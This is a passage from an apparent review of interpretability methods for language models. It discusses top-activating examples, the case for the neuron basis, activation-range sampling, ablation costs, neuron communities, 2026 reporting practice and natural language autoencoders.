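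A further test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group affecting the answer to a given prompt. A language model ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have that effect. A score of 0 meant always ranking the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 with only the top examples, 0.381 with the features' main downstream connections added, and 0.355 with the words each feature directly promotes added as well.

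Top examples were therefore barely better than guessing. But the researchers had deliberately chosen features that looked alike, so top examples may distinguish ordinary features better. The researchers also call their work preliminary.

### The case for returning to neurons

Some researchers now think neurons looked uninterpretable because earlier methods examined only what activated them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also examine what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" in response to text about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author. These inputs have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the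 cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata examines each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 per cent of these "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate depends partly on how much he counts weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata considers these related extensions of its main job, but a description based only on the strongest activations would omit them.

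His conclusions are controversial. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Christopher Potts, one of the researchers who tested GPT-4's explanations, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models.

A companion paper by Curt Tigges and coauthors measured how many neurons a model needs for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping only the most active 7.8 per cent of neurons in the parts of a Qwen model that process each token increased its loss by 2.9 per cent. With the same limit on loss, the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 per cent of its neurons and the smallest 37.9 per cent.

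This supports focusing on the neurons that respond most strongly to a given token, but not on the tokens that activate a given neuron most strongly. If the Qwen model used its neurons equally often, each neuron would be among the 7.8 per cent on 78,000 of every million tokens. A list of the neuron's ten strongest activations would include almost none of those tokens.

### What to report besides the optimum, and what it costs

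A description of a unit should include examples from its whole range of activations. Finding them takes little extra computation, because the search for top examples already calculates every activation. Most of the extra work is in judging them. Covering all 11 intervals for each of the 3,636 features that Bricken and colleagues kept would mean judging about 40,000 intervals, roughly a hundred times as many as their annotator scored.

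How activations are divided into ranges also matters. If a unit has a million nonzero activations that follow an exponential distribution, its maximum is about 14 times its average, and the lowest of 11 equally wide intervals contains roughly 70 per cent of the activations. Using 11 groups with equal numbers of activations represents ordinary inputs better, but puts everything from about 2.4 times the average to the maximum in one group. With either method, reporting how many inputs fall in each range would help readers.

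The inputs that activate a unit least can reveal what suppresses it, as they did for neurons in V4. Researchers can find these inputs while searching for the most-activating ones if they record each value before the network sets negative values to zero, as Hesse and colleagues did. For units that pass on both positive and negative values, researchers need to describe both the most- and least-activating inputs, which doubles the work of interpretation.

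Researchers should also use the description to predict activations on new inputs. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this with a language model for 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000. Random texts are not enough, because they seldom contain what rare features respond to. Researchers also need to test inputs that fit the description and inputs that activate the unit, as Huang and colleagues did, and someone has to check that a language model has classified these inputs correctly.

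Measuring what a unit contributes takes a lot of computation, because each change to its activation requires rerunning at least the later part of the network. Testing all 3,636 features separately would take 3,636 runs for every text. The result also depends on the task and on the value substituted for the activation, and a unit may seem unimportant only because another can take its place. Testing pairs would catch some of these cases, but 3,636 features form 6.6 million pairs.

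Researchers can reduce the work by first identifying groups of units that probably work together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B using ten million prompts. One group of six neurons helps the model predict the word "an". Removing these six changed the model's predictions by a median of 4.99, on a scale where 0 means no change. Keeping them and four neurons that are always active, while removing all the others in the same six layers, changed the predictions by only 0.053. The group was therefore necessary and nearly sufficient within those layers, which a list of its preferred inputs could not have shown.

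### Reporting practice in late 2026

Researchers still commonly start with the examples that most activate a feature, but they check them in different ways. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a language model the ten tokens that most activate a feature and 15 that do not activate it. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a feature from up to five top samples, then tests the description on new activating samples and random ones. These methods can miss a change in the feature's meaning at moderate activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this by sampling documents at different activation strengths and asking a language model to predict how strongly each activates the feature.

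Some large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to describe every component of a model. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced such a change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how they interact. It now prioritises work that can improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating unwanted behaviour and monitoring models' internal activity.

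One newer method describes a model's internal state without interpreting its units separately. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn a full list of activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. The text therefore has to describe the model's current state, rather than the inputs that would drive one unit hardest. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the text to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompts.
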